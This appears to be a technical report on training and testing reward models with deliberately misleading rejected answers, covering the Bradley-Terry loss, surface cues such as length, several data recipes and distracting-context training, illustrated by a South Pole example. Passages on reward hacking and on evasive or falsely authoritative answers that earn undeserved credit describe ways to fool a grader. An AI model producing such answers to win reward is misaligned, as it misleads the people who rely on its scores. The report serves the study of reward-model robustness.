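# Training reward models on deliberately misleading rejected answers: distracting context, surface cues and factual robustness

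## What does a reward model learn from a pair of answers?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for the answer. Developers use reward models in the later stages of training a language model, where the score replaces a person's opinion. They usually train the reward model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Training adjusts the network until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones.

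For most preference pairs, one or more language models answer a prompt, and a person or another model picks the better answer. Some datasets instead use rejected answers that are deliberately wrong but meant to look at least as good as the chosen ones.

Take the question of who led the first party to reach the South Pole. A plain, correct answer needs five words: "Roald Amundsen, in December 1911." A misleading one might run to forty-five: "Captain Robert Falcon Scott of the Royal Navy led the first party to reach the South Pole. Scott and four companions hauled their sledges up the Beardmore Glacier and arrived on 17 January 1912, an achievement that remains among the most celebrated in polar exploration." The details in the second answer are accurate, except for the one claim that answers the question. (Scott arrived about five weeks after Amundsen.)

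The mistake in the Scott answer is a planted error if someone told a language model to include a false claim, and a natural error if a model produced the same text in an attempt to answer correctly. The length, exact date, naval rank and assured tone are surface cues, features that can predict the label without making an answer correct. Factual robustness is how reliably a reward model ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, such as the Amundsen answer above the Scott answer, when style, wording or context changes.

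### From a label to a loss

An optimizer cannot work with the word "chosen", so the label has to become a quantity to minimize. The standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the derivation. Each answer has a hidden positive strength $p$, and answer 1 beats answer 2 with probability $p_1/(p_1+p_2)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score, gives

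$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}})}$$

The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\text{loss} = \log\big(1 + \exp(r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}})\big)$$

Suppose the Amundsen answer carries the label "chosen". Three possible states of a reward model then look like this:

| Amundsen score | Scott score | Gap | Probability | Loss |
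|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 |

The loss is about seventeen times as large when the reward model scores the rejected answer two points above the preferred one as when it scores the preferred answer two points above the rejected one. The loss never reaches zero, so widening the gap in favor of the preferred answer always lowers it a little.

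The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 3 and 1 give the same loss as scores of −40 and −42. More generally, Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. So there is no score above which an answer counts as true. The label does not establish that the chosen answer is true either because, as Lambert points out, that answer is often just the better of the two, and both may be wrong.

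Guaranteeing that every chosen answer is correct and every rejected one incorrect doesn't change the mathematics. Lambert classes a model trained on such pairs as an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. An outcome reward model differs because it learns from a separate correct-or-incorrect label on each answer.

### Different rules, same loss

Only the label and the difference between the two scores enter the loss. The reason for the label does not. A toy reward model makes the consequence concrete. Let it compute its score from two features:

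$$r = a \times (\text{1 if correct, 0 if not}) + b \times \frac{\text{length in words}}{10}$$

The Scott answer is forty words longer, so the gap between the answers is $a - 4b$. Setting $a = 2$ and $b = 0$ gives a gap of 2, and so does setting $a = 0$ and $b = -0.5$. The loss is 0.13 either way, although the first setting depends only on correctness and the second only on brevity. The two settings give different gaps on a question whose correct answer is forty words longer than the wrong one. The gap there is $a + 4b$, which is still 2 for the first setting but −2 for the second, whose loss rises to 2.13.

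A real reward model has no ready-made input called "correct", and the rule it learns depends on the gradients and on how easily the network can compute each feature. But the ambiguity is the same, because any feature that separates chosen from rejected answers more often than chance can lower the loss. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) starts with a reward model that exploits surface cues that predict the chosen answer in its training data. Relying on such a cue becomes a problem when the model scores answers for which the cue no longer matches the label.

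Statistical theory offers only a limited guarantee here. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) cites a large body of work showing that maximum likelihood, the fitting method behind this loss, recovers the true scores when the data follow the Bradley-Terry model. The "true" scores are the ones that generated the labels, whatever those labels reward. The model also makes strong assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists among them that a single number determines preferences, that preferences are transitive, and that pairs are independent of one another, and it notes that real data often violate these assumptions. Pairs with planted errors also fit the model poorly because the recipe fixes the label before anyone compares the answers.

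Human labels introduce other cues. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Lambert also lists a preference for long answers, certain formatting habits, and answers that agree with the user. A labeller who knows no polar history could easily choose Scott. The loss would then push the scores in the wrong direction, with no mathematical check to catch the mistake.

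Labellers also often disagree. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, cite agreement of 66 per cent and 63 per cent for two earlier collections of human comparisons, where chance agreement would be 50 per cent. On their own pairs, which they checked by hand so that one answer was objectively better, expert annotators agreed 94 per cent of the time. Planting errors is appealing partly because whoever plants the error knows which answer is wrong, provided the generator followed the instructions.

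### Scalar models and judges

The reward models described so far are scalar models, which score one answer at a time. Developers build them by adding a small linear layer to a language model. This layer turns the network's internal state at the end of the text into a number, which is the score.

The alternative is to use a language model as a judge. Zeng and colleagues describe this kind of evaluator as a strong base model combined with a prompting strategy. It receives an instruction and two answers side by side, and writes which answer is better. Its verdict can change when the answers swap places. A scalar model scores each answer separately, so their order has no effect and the scores always give one consistent ranking of the answers to a prompt. However, a judge can be given instructions about what to ignore. Lambert reprints a well-known judging prompt that tells the judge not to let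 the length of the answers influence its verdict, whereas a scalar model ordinarily learns to ignore length only through training.

Developers can train judges on preference pairs as well. Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) used the same misleading pairs to train a judge and a scalar reward model in *OffsetBias*, partly because the scalar model isolates the effect of the data from the effects of prompting and written feedback. Neither kind is plainly the better evaluator, and both ranked near the top of the results table in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). Much of the evidence on misleading answers comes from judges. It probably carries over to scalar models in part, but how much has to be checked case by case.

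### Where the scores go

The simplest use is best-of-N sampling: generate N answers, score them all, and keep the one with the highest score. The language model itself does not change. Suppose one answer in twenty resembles the Scott answer. A batch of sixteen then contains at least one of them with a probability of 56 per cent, and a reward model that overrates it can hand it to the user. Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model, called the policy in this setting, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty with strength $\beta$ holds the policy near the model it started from. For the idealized version of this trade-off Zhao derives the exact solution, in which each answer's original probability grows in proportion to $\exp(r/\beta)$. With $\beta = 1$, a reward model that puts Scott two points above Amundsen multiplies the odds of the Scott answer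 against the Amundsen answer by about 7.4. With $\beta = 0.5$ the factor is about 55. Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. It keeps the logistic loss and puts another quantity in the place of the score:

$$\beta \log \frac{\text{probability of the answer under the policy}}{\text{its probability under the starting model}}$$

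A surface cue in the pairs then acts on the policy directly, and there is no separate reward model for anyone to test beforehand.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Researchers call a rejected answer adversarial when it is wrong but looks good to a reward model. They use the word in two ways, and what a reward model can learn from the data depends on which one they mean.

In one usage, a misleading answer is one that somebody wrote to mislead. LLMBar, a benchmark by Zeng and colleagues, is an early example. Its adversarial part pairs an output that follows the instruction with one that departs from it but tends to have a more polished tone or better format. Its natural part uses hand-corrected pairs from existing preference datasets. GPT-4, the strongest judge tested, picked the right output in 93.5 per cent of the natural cases and 73.1 per cent of the adversarial ones. Part of the gap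 arises because the team discarded candidates that ChatGPT-based judges mostly got right. Adding a few explicit rules to the prompt, such as to put honest execution of the instruction first, raised GPT-4's adversarial score to 80.8 per cent. The design is still more useful than the percentages, which are a poor guide to current models because the judges date from 2023.

In the other usage, someone starts with a particular reward model and searches for answers it overrates, for instance by sampling many answers or by training a generator to raise the score. These answers may not fool a person at all. Zhao describes reward hacking as a policy finding answers that score well but fail the real purpose. This account suggests that such answers exist because optimization reaches kinds of answers that the preference data hardly cover, where the reward model must extrapolate the score.

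The Scott answer is adversarial in the first sense whatever score it gets. In the second sense, it is adversarial only for a reward model that overrates it. Some datasets fall in between. Park and colleagues had language models write misleading answers, then applied difficulty filtering, keeping only the pairs that at least one of two existing models judged wrongly.

Zhao notes that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the data may teach a reward model a preference about format and nothing subtle about truth. Park and colleagues hope that wrong answers written in an attractive style will offset models' existing preference for style, so that correctness decides the score. But such answers could also teach a new bias. If the rejected answer is always the long, confident one, the model can fit the labels as well by penalizing length and confidence as by penalizing falsehood.

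## How are misleading rejected answers written?

Writing misleading answers by hand is slow. Zeng and colleagues wrote 46 of the 319 adversarial pairs in LLMBar by hand and assembled the rest mostly from language model output. Larger datasets rely almost entirely on language models. The instructions given to the model largely determine whether the rejected answer contains a false statement and how far it differs from the chosen answer in length and style.

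### A good answer to a different question

If one word in the South Pole question is changed so that it asks who led the *second* party to get there, a strong language model might answer, "Captain Robert Falcon Scott led the second party to reach the South Pole, hauling sledges up the Beardmore Glacier and arriving with four companions on 17 January 1912." Every part of that answer is true, but it is off-topic under the original question. It looks better informed than the chosen answer, "Roald Amundsen, in December 1911", but does not say who got there first.

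Zeng and colleagues built off-topic answers in two ways. For 134 pairs they searched for the altered question instead of writing it. They took an instruction $I$ from an existing dataset and looked through the same dataset for the instruction closest in meaning, but not too close:

$$I' = \underset{I'':\ \text{sim}(I, I'') < \epsilon}{\arg\max}\ \text{sim}(I, I'')$$

Here sim is a similarity score that a separate model computes from the two texts, and $\epsilon$ is a cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.9, the search would skip a paraphrase of the South Pole question that scores 0.95 and pick a question about the first flight over the Pole that scores 0.85. A small, fairly weak model (a version of LLaMA-7B) then answered the original instruction, and the dataset's reference answer to the neighboring instruction became the rejected answer. The reference answers came from stronger models or from people,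 so the rejected answer tended to read better, as intended.

For another 92 pairs, GPT-4 was prompted to write an altered instruction whose correct answer would look as much as possible like a correct answer to the original, without being one. For example, it changed a question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry" to one about "bigger fish to fry", and the rejected answer competently explains the familiar idiom. ChatGPT almost always failed at this task. GPT-4 succeeded, but often by swapping a phrase for a related one, so its altered questions were less varied than those from the search.

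Park and colleagues reused that prompt to build their training set, OffsetBias. GPT-4 altered instructions from four public datasets and wrote the rejected answers by answering the altered versions. The chosen answers came from GPT-3.5 or from the datasets themselves. The team also had GPT-4 check whether each altered instruction meant the same as the original. This check is necessary because the two can be so similar that a good answer to one is also a good answer to the other. In one example that Zeng and colleagues print, GPT-4 turned a question about why people feel remorse over immoral actions into one about why people feel guilt over unethical behavior.

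Answers to clearly different questions can still overlap. In one OffsetBias pair, the instruction is to give ten ways to conserve energy. The chosen answer is a plain list of ten. The rejected answer gives ten ways to save water in much greater detail, but both lists recommend shorter showers.

A reward model can reject the off-topic Scott answer without knowing any polar history, because the words "the second party" are enough to rule it out. Off-topic pairs can therefore teach a model to compare an answer with its question without much improving its ability to recognize a false statement.

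### Asking for a mistake

A more direct method is to tell a model to answer the original question badly. Zeng and colleagues asked GPT-4 for unhelpful answers that resemble correct ones, but most of the results were unusable. Some were correct, and others were obviously bad. When asked to explain why 4/16 equals 1/4, for example, GPT-4 wrote that the number 4 was playing hide and seek in the fraction. Only 47 pairs in LLMBar come from this method.

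Park and colleagues first asked GPT-4 for wrong answers with a particular quality that judges are known to overrate, such as great length or exact figures and cited sources. GPT-4 struggled to make such answers wrong at the right level of difficulty. Asking for a particular kind of error worked better, though the team reports this as experience from building the dataset and gives no side-by-side numbers. They then relied on GPT-4 to supply the attractive style unprompted, which it tends to do, since its answers run long. This method does not control which surface cues accompany the error.

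The final prompts cover five error types, and each prompt contains one worked example for the instruction "Describe a type of bird". The South Pole versions in this report are new.

| Error type | Worked example in the prompt | South Pole version |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | A full description of the kookaburra, which it places in Korea | Scott led the first party |
| Incomplete answer | One sentence: the kookaburra is a medium-sized Australian bird | "A Norwegian expedition", with no leader |
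| Irrelevant parts | Names the kookaburra, then moves on to tourism in Australia | Mentions Norway, then describes its skiing traditions |
| Missing necessary parts | A general account of birds, with no particular type | A long account of dogs, depots and routes that names nobody |
| Deviation from the instruction | The same general account of birds | An explanation of what leading a polar party involved |

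Of the worked examples, only the Korean kookaburra relies on a plainly false claim. The others fail because they omit relevant information or include irrelevant material. Two error types share the same example answer, and the last one is close to an off-topic answer. An "erroneous" label in this dataset therefore often means unhelpful rather than untrue, which matters when using the pairs to improve factual robustness.

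The prompts also make the generator explain the error before writing the answer, whereas Zeng and colleagues had forbidden any explanation. In an OffsetBias pair about setting up an online store, the generator first writes that it will claim a physical shop is necessary, and that this may seem logical to some readers. It then writes an otherwise sensible guide that opens with the false requirement. The explanation records where the error is supposed to be, and is not part of the rejected answer.

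### Changing one detail

A rejected answer written from scratch differs from the chosen one in wording, length and often authorship, as well as in the error. Editing a good answer to add the error avoids most of these other differences. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, use edits in Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs that they also offer as a recipe for training data. Each pair contains two trajectories, which are full records of a model's work on a task: the user's messages, the model's calls to tools such as a search engine, the results of those calls, and the model's replies.

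Some edits follow fixed rules. They replace one entity with another, drop one of the user's constraints, alter a number or a budget, insert a needless tool call, or repeat a failed call unchanged. For a question about who first reached the South Pole and when, an entity swap turns "Roald Amundsen, in December 1911" into "Robert Scott, in December 1911". The length and format stay the same, but the date is still Amundsen's, so a reward model could learn to detect the mismatch between name and date without learning who arrived first.

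A language model makes other edits by taking one of the highest-scoring trajectories and changing a little of the text that the user sees. It leaves the recorded tool calls and results unchanged. For example, a search result in the record might say that Amundsen reached the South Pole on 14 December 1911 and Scott five weeks later, while the edited reply says Scott got there first. The reward model can detect this error from the record alone. Each edit is meant to introduce a single fault, such as following a plan after the user has changed the requirements.

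About 70 per cent of the benchmark's trajectories are ordinary attempts by a range of models. The rest were deliberately altered, 22 per cent with model-written edits and 8 per cent with rule-based ones. For the South Pole question, a natural error could be found by letting many models search and answer until one named Scott unprompted. The percentages seem to cover chosen and rejected trajectories together, so planted errors may well account for more than 30 per cent of the rejected ones.

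Wang and colleagues also considered length when they paired trajectories. In the group on recovering from tool errors, chosen trajectories average 4,545 tokens and rejected ones 4,462, including the context they share. Refusals of unsafe requests are the exception, averaging 1,219 tokens for chosen trajectories and 2,233 for rejected ones, because a good refusal is usually short and complying takes much more text.

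### Rewriting a correct solution at the same length

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps updating the reward model while it scores a language model's solutions to mathematics problems, so it needs new pairs of answers throughout training. The chosen answer in each pair is one of the language model's own solutions, accepted by a rule-based checker that extracts the final result and compares it with a reference answer. An assistant model then rewrites this solution into a wrong one, which becomes the rejected answer.

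Under the rewriting prompt, a rejected answer should contain wrong reasoning throughout, a wrong result, and plausible-sounding information, and it should look like a real attempt. It should also be about as long as the correct solution, which is a simple way to weaken length as the most obvious surface cue. A correct South Pole solution might read, "Amundsen reached the Pole on 14 December 1911 and Scott on 17 January 1912, so Amundsen led the first party." Swapping the two names throughout gives an equally long and equally confident rejected answer in which both dates and the conclusion are wrong.

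The answers this method produces probably resemble real model errors less than Hong and colleagues expect. The prompt asks for a "completely incorrect" response, whereas a solver who slips usually makes one mistake in an otherwise sound solution. A reward model might learn to recognize solutions that are wrong from the first line but still miss a single lost minus sign. The two solutions should at least be close in style, because the assistant in their experiments was the same small model that the training started from.

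Training with these updates raised the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on five mathematics benchmarks from 54.9 to 58.0 per cent. With a fixed reward model the average fell to 38.9, and with rewards from the rule-based checker alone it was 57.5. These results are good evidence for updating the reward model, but they provide little evidence about length-matched rewriting in particular, because no run used a different kind of rejected answer.

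### Evasion and false authority

An answer can also mislead by being noncommittal. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to use a checklist to score answers to questions about images. They then wrote 1,000 abnormal answers, 250 of each of four types, to see which types still earned credit. The last column of the table gives the rate of undeserved credit.

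| Type | South Pole version | Undeserved credit |
|---|---|---|
| No final answer | Discusses how historians settle claims of priority, but names no leader | 11.5% |
| Irrelevant | A fluent account of the Antarctic climate | 1.5% |
| Wrong but plausible | The Scott answer | 5.6% |
| Adversarial | "The commander whose expedition met the accepted criterion of polar priority" | 18.0% |

The adversarial type covers three patterns, which the team found by first attacking the reward model. The first replaces the answer with technical-sounding description, as in the table. The second builds an elaborate formula and asserts that it simplifies to the desired result, so it suits mathematics problems better than the South Pole question. The third reasons soundly but makes the wrong choice. For example, an answer might give both arrival dates correctly and then name Scott.

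Yu and colleagues used these answers only to test the reward model. In their normal setup, the model is not given the reference values for criteria that a program can check. It extracts the relevant value from the answer, and the program compares that value with the reference. When the team gave the model the reference values, its accuracy on ordinary answers fell only from 95.0 to 94.6 per cent, but undeserved credit rose from 18.0 to 22.4 per cent on adversarial answers and from 11.5 to 15.7 per cent on answers with no conclusion. The model probably copied the correct value from the reference instead of extracting it from the answer. Removing the program's check had a similar effect.

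This weakness could affect *Cooper*, whose reward model receives the reference answer as part of its input. But that model outputs a scalar score instead of writing out its verdicts, so the weakness may not carry over.

The full scoring method of Yu and colleagues raised a vision-language model's average on 15 benchmarks from 73.5 to as much as 78.2. The abnormal answers did not contribute directly to that gain because they were never in the training data. It is not yet known whether they would make good rejected answers, but evasive answers often received undeserved credit, which suggests a gap that the usual planted falsehoods would not fill.

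### Checking that the wrong answer is wrong

A generator asked for a wrong answer may still produce a correct one, and the preferred answer can also be wrong. In one LLMBar pair, the small model was asked for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4, and its preferred answer was 144. The rejected answer explained the general formula, $6s^2$, without giving a number. Zeng and colleagues checked the pairs by hand and corrected 144 to 96.

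Nobody can do that for a large training set. Park and colleagues gave GPT-4 each instruction with its supposedly wrong answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and discarded it if GPT-4 said yes. This check uses no reference answer, so it is limited by what GPT-4 knows. It would surely catch the claim about Scott, but it is much less useful for obscure facts, and GPT-4 had written most of the answers it was checking. The paper describes no similar check on the chosen answers, where the cube problem arose.

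Mathematics allows a firmer test, but the one in *Cooper* relies on the rule-based checker's rejections, which are less reliable than its acceptances. *Cooper* repeats the rewriting of each solution until the checker marks the result wrong, and justifies this by the checker's high precision, which measures only how often accepted solutions are correct. On a set of 1,098 solutions, half of them correct, the checker accepted 360, of which 345 (96 per cent) were correct. It rejected the other 738, but 204 of those (28 per cent) were also correct, and it had often rejected them because it could not read their format. Among the rewritten solutions, the share wrongly marked as incorrect is probably well below 28 per cent, since the prompt demanded a wrong result, but a correct solution in an unusual format could still be used as a rejected answer.

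Several judges can do better than one. Two language models reviewed every abnormal answer that Yu and colleagues used, and a simple program removed answers that contained the target by accident. It would remove, for example, an "evasive" South Pole answer that mentions Amundsen. For Plan-RewardBench, three judges, none of which also generated trajectories, score each trajectory from 1 to 5, and the median becomes its score. Trajectories are reviewed again if the scores differ by two or more points or the judges disagree about a serious fault, and Wang and colleagues discard any that remain unclear. People then compared 291 of the finished pairs. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from 0.71 for complex planning to 0.86 for refusals. Even careful readers therefore sometimes disagree about which plan is worse, though they should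 disagree less about a wrong name or number.

### Keeping the hard pairs

A wrong answer teaches a reward model very little if the model already scores it far below the chosen one. Difficulty filtering removes such pairs. For LLMBar, four ChatGPT-based judges each compared the answers in both orders, and the filter counted the eight verdicts on each pair. OffsetBias used two models as filters, GPT-3.5 and a small judge that Park and colleagues had trained on existing preference data, and dropped a pair only if both chose correctly.

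The checks and the filter together removed about 60 per cent of the candidates generated for OffsetBias. The finished dataset has 8,504 pairs, which implies there were roughly 21,000 candidates. Of the final pairs, 3,062 contain off-topic answers and 5,442 contain erroneous ones. GPT-4 wrote all of the off-topic answers and 4,398 of the erroneous ones, and Claude 3 Opus wrote the other 1,044.

However, filtering by difficulty also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidate pairs are mislabelled because the "rejected" answer is really the better one, and that two filter models each pick the better answer 80 per cent of the time, independently of each other. The filter drops a pair when both models agree with its label. This happens for 64 per cent of correctly labelled pairs, so 342 of 950 survive, but for only 4 per cent of mislabelled pairs, so 48 of 50 survive.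 The share of wrong labels grows from 5 per cent to 12 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the share rises whenever the filter models are better than chance. Checking that rejected answers are really worse therefore matters more when a difficulty filter follows.

In Plan-RewardBench, Wang and colleagues make some pairs hard by choosing trajectories whose median scores differ by one point. A separate judge then compares the two, and the researchers keep the pair only if the judge agrees with the label. This makes the labels more reliable but risks discarding pairs that fool a strong judge. OffsetBias instead keeps pairs on which a weaker judge fails, so more of its labels are doubtful.

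### What each recipe costs and leaves behind

None of these teams measured realism or cost directly, so the entries below are judgements from how each recipe works.

| Recipe | Realism | Cost | Reliability of the label | Traces in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-topic answer | Natural prose, but an unusual way to fail | Five or six model calls per candidate | Weak where the two questions overlap | Often longer, from a stronger writer; contains words from the other question |
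| Planted error | Moderate; the generator chooses what to get wrong | About four calls per candidate | Limited by the checking model's knowledge | The generator's style, often greater length |
| Rule-based change | Low, except for common slips | Almost nothing for the change itself | High if the changed detail is the answer | Details that no longer fit together |
| Model-written minimal edit | Fairly high | One edit, then several judges | Good for facts, less so for plans | Few, apart from conflict with the surrounding text |
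| Length-matched rewrite | Low if every step is wrong | One small model and a rule-based check, with retries | Good when the checker can read the format | The rewriter's habits; little difference in length |
| Evasive or falsely authoritative answer | Plausible for a model trained to raise its score | One call and two judges, plus a search for attacks | Good, because a missing answer is easy to confirm | Jargon, vagueness, no clear conclusion |

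The call counts for the first two rows follow the steps in OffsetBias. With 60 per cent of the candidates discarded, each surviving pair takes at most ten to fifteen calls, and fewer when a candidate fails an early check. These calls are cheap compared with a human expert's time. Making the label trustworthy is harder, because stronger checks need either more judges or a subject like mathematics, where a program can compare results.

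The traces that each method leaves in the answers are harder to assess. GPT-4 wrote 88 per cent of the rejected answers in OffsetBias, while the chosen ones came from a variety of models. Park and colleagues also deliberately made the rejected answers longer, whereas the chosen answer tends to be longer in most of the other judge models' training sets they examined. Whether these opposite length imbalances cancel depends on how the datasets are mixed, and the team advises against training on OffsetBias alone. Swapping a name or making a small edit avoids such imbalances in length and authorship but produces inconsistent answers, such as "Robert Scott, in December 1911", which pairs Scott with the date Amundsen reached the South Pole. A model that had wrongly learned that Scott won the race would make a more consistent mistake.

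## How is distracting context used to produce and test wrong answers?

A language model can produce an internally consistent wrong answer without being instructed to. Suppose the question about the first party to reach the South Pole comes with a line from a museum leaflet: "Captain Scott's party was the first to reach the South Pole, arriving on 17 January 1912." A model that relies on the leaflet will wrongly answer, "Captain Robert Falcon Scott, in January 1912." The date is correct for Scott's arrival, so a reward model has no mismatch between name and date to detect.

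The leaflet is distracting context, which is irrelevant or misleading text that tends to pull an answer towards a wrong claim. The error is partly planted, because someone wrote the false claim, and partly natural, because the model repeated it while trying to answer correctly. What a reward model can learn from the Scott answer depends on where the leaflet ends up.

### Where the leaflet goes

Once the generator has answered, the developer can delete the distracting context from the prompt. The reward model then sees only the question and the two answers, so it has to know the correct answer to rank them for the right reason. But the rejected answer may still mention the deleted context. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a misleading handout led a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to choose the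 wrong option. Its answer explained that "the handout's statement aligns with Option B". If the handout is missing from the prompt, the reward model can use any mention of it to identify the rejected answer without knowing which option is correct.

The leaflet can instead stay in the prompt, so that it is also part of the reward model's input. The pair could then teach the reward model to check a document against facts it has already learned, but it could equally teach the model to give a lower score to any answer that agrees with the document. The right label also depends more on the task, because the Scott answer would be correct if the user had asked what was written in the leaflet.

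The generator can instead write the misleading material into the rejected answer and leave only the question in the prompt. For example, the rejected answer might read: "A museum leaflet records that Captain Scott's party was the first to reach the South Pole. The answer is therefore Captain Scott." Such a pair could teach a reward model to judge the evidence an answer offers, or merely to penalize quotations. The wrong mathematics solutions in *Cooper* are similar, but Hong and colleagues forbid irrelevant content in their prompt, so those solutions mislead through bad reasoning, not digressions.

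### Why misleading documents alone teach distrust

Leaving documents in the prompt causes trouble when the answer that follows the document is always the rejected one. The toy reward model from the first section shows why, if agreement with the document replaces length:

$$r = a \times (\text{1 if correct, 0 if not}) + c \times (\text{1 if the answer repeats the document's claim, 0 if not})$$

With the misleading leaflet in the prompt, the Amundsen answer scores $a$ and the Scott answer scores $c$, so the gap is $a - c$. The gap is $a + c$ with a leaflet that correctly names Amundsen, and $a$ with no leaflet or one about penguins. The table gives the loss for three versions of the model.

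| What the score depends on | $a$ | $c$ | Misleading leaflet | None or irrelevant | Correct leaflet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Distrust of the leaflet | 0 | −2 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 2.13 |
| Both | 2 | −2 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

If every training prompt contains a misleading leaflet, rewarding distrust of the leaflet fits the labels exactly as well as rewarding correct answers. The last row is more worrying because a model that has already learned the relevant facts about the Pole can still cut its loss from 0.13 to 0.02 by adding distrust, so training pushes it toward distrust.

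Pairs with no leaflet or an irrelevant one favor a larger $a$, but their loss does not depend on $c$. Only pairs with a correct leaflet favor a larger $c$. When misleading and correct leaflets are equally common, the average of the losses at $a - c$ and $a + c$ is smallest at $c = 0$ because the loss curve is convex. Agreement with the document then no longer helps predict the label.

### Training on four versions of each prompt

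Sun and colleagues apply this idea to models that answer questions. They first built MIST, a benchmark of 1,000 questions, 800 from existing tests and 200 new. Each question appears in four versions. For the South Pole question, the clean version would be the question alone. The misleading version would add the leaflet that names Scott, the correct-context version would add a leaflet in the same style that names Amundsen, and the irrelevant version would add a leaflet of similar length that names neither man. Because the question and its right answer stay the same, a change in accuracy can be attributed to the added text.

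Their main measure is the share of questions that a model gets wrong in the misleading version, among those it answers correctly in the clean version. This separates the effect of the distractor from the model simply not knowing the answer.

The training method, Selective Context Preference Optimization (SCOPE), starts from 5,000 other questions. The researchers run a model on each question and keep those it answers incorrectly when given the misleading text. The incorrect answer becomes the rejected one, and the chosen answer is normally the same model's correct answer to the clean version. If the model has no correct answer to the clean version, it tries again with a hint, which the researchers leave out of the training prompt. This yielded 1,393 answer pairs for Qwen3-4B, 82 of them with a hinted answer, and 2,360 for Llama-3.2-3B, 887 of them with a hinted answer.

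Each pair of answers then goes under all four versions of its prompt. DPO trains the answering model directly on the result, giving each version equal weight:

$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(L_{\text{misleading}} + L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{correct}} + L_{\text{irrelevant}}\right)$$

For comparison, the team ran DPO for the same 300 steps on the misleading versions alone. The first four numeric columns give accuracy in per cent, and the last gives the share of correct answers that became wrong when misleading text was added.

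| Model and training | Clean | Misleading | Correct context | Irrelevant | Overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 94.5 | 62.5 | 98.1 | 92.6 | 35.0 |
| Misleading only | 91.7 | 80.5 | 95.4 | 92.5 | 19.1 |
| SCOPE | 95.0 | 80.7 | 98.1 | 94.3 | 16.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | 69.5 | 54.4 | 78.5 | 69.3 | 31.5 |
| Misleading only | 70.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 23.3 |
| SCOPE | 72.0 | 63.1 | 80.0 | 71.6 | 20.6 |

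The Llama model trained only on misleading versions clearly shows the predicted distrust. Its accuracy with a correct hint fell from 78.5 to 56.4 per cent, well below the 70.9 per cent it reached with no hint. Qwen lost only 2.7 points in the same condition and still did better with a correct hint than without one. The size of the effect therefore varies greatly between models. Each result comes from a single training run. Overfitting may also account for part of Llama's fall, because the misleading-only run spent the same number of steps on fewer distinct prompts and so probably repeated each one about four times as often.

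SCOPE avoids the damage on both models. Its advantage in resisting misleading text is smaller than it appears in the table, because warning the untrained model that outside context may be unreliable works nearly as well. The warning reduced the share of overturned answers to 18.3 per cent for Qwen and 21.6 per cent for Llama. But it lowered Qwen's score by 1.7 points on clean questions and 1.6 points with correct context, while SCOPE lowered neither score.

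A reward model trained on the same quartets would probably not learn to discount the document, but it might not learn to use it either. The same answer is preferred under all four prompts, so the model can predict every label from the answers alone. It could even rely on leftover mentions of a handout, because the researchers filter such phrases out of the hinted chosen answers but describe no such filter for the rejected ones. The answers alone would not be enough if the training data included pairs whose preferred answer changes with the prompt.

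### How much distractors hurt models that answer questions

Most research on distractors studies models that answer questions. It shows which kinds of text reliably lead these models to wrong answers, and so could be used to generate rejected answers, but not what a reward model would learn from those answers.

Misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 17.1 percentage points across the 23 models that Sun and colleagues tested. GPT-5.5 (April 2026 version) fell from 96.0 to 86.1 per cent with misleading text, but scored 96.1 per cent with irrelevant text. The effect depended on the false claim's apparent source. Claims attributed to a retrieved document overturned 25.5 per cent of GPT-5.5's correct answers and claims attributed to an answer key overturned 18.3 per cent, but claims presented as the user's own belief overturned none. Putting the falsehood in a document is therefore the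 most effective of these three ways to get distracted answers from a strong model.

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, report larger losses. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, adds distractors to 11 existing datasets that cover document search, reasoning, alignment and tool use. Each distractor is a random document, a random chat history, or a "hard negative", which a language model writes to resemble the question without helping to answer it. Gemini-2.5-Pro's average score fell from 77.8 without distractors to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with random chats and 48.0 with hard negatives. Across all models and distractors, the relative drops ranged from 8 to 81 per cent.

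The largest of those drops, 81 per cent, is partly due to Lee and colleagues' use of the harmonic mean, which gives great weight to the lowest score in a set. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and whose score on one tool-use dataset fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary mean over the same 11 scores, its drop is about 45 per cent, and Gemini-2.5-Pro's drop with hard negatives is 29 per cent instead of 38. These are still large losses, but the models date from 2025, and the results from MIST suggest that newer ones cope much better with text that is merely irrelevant.

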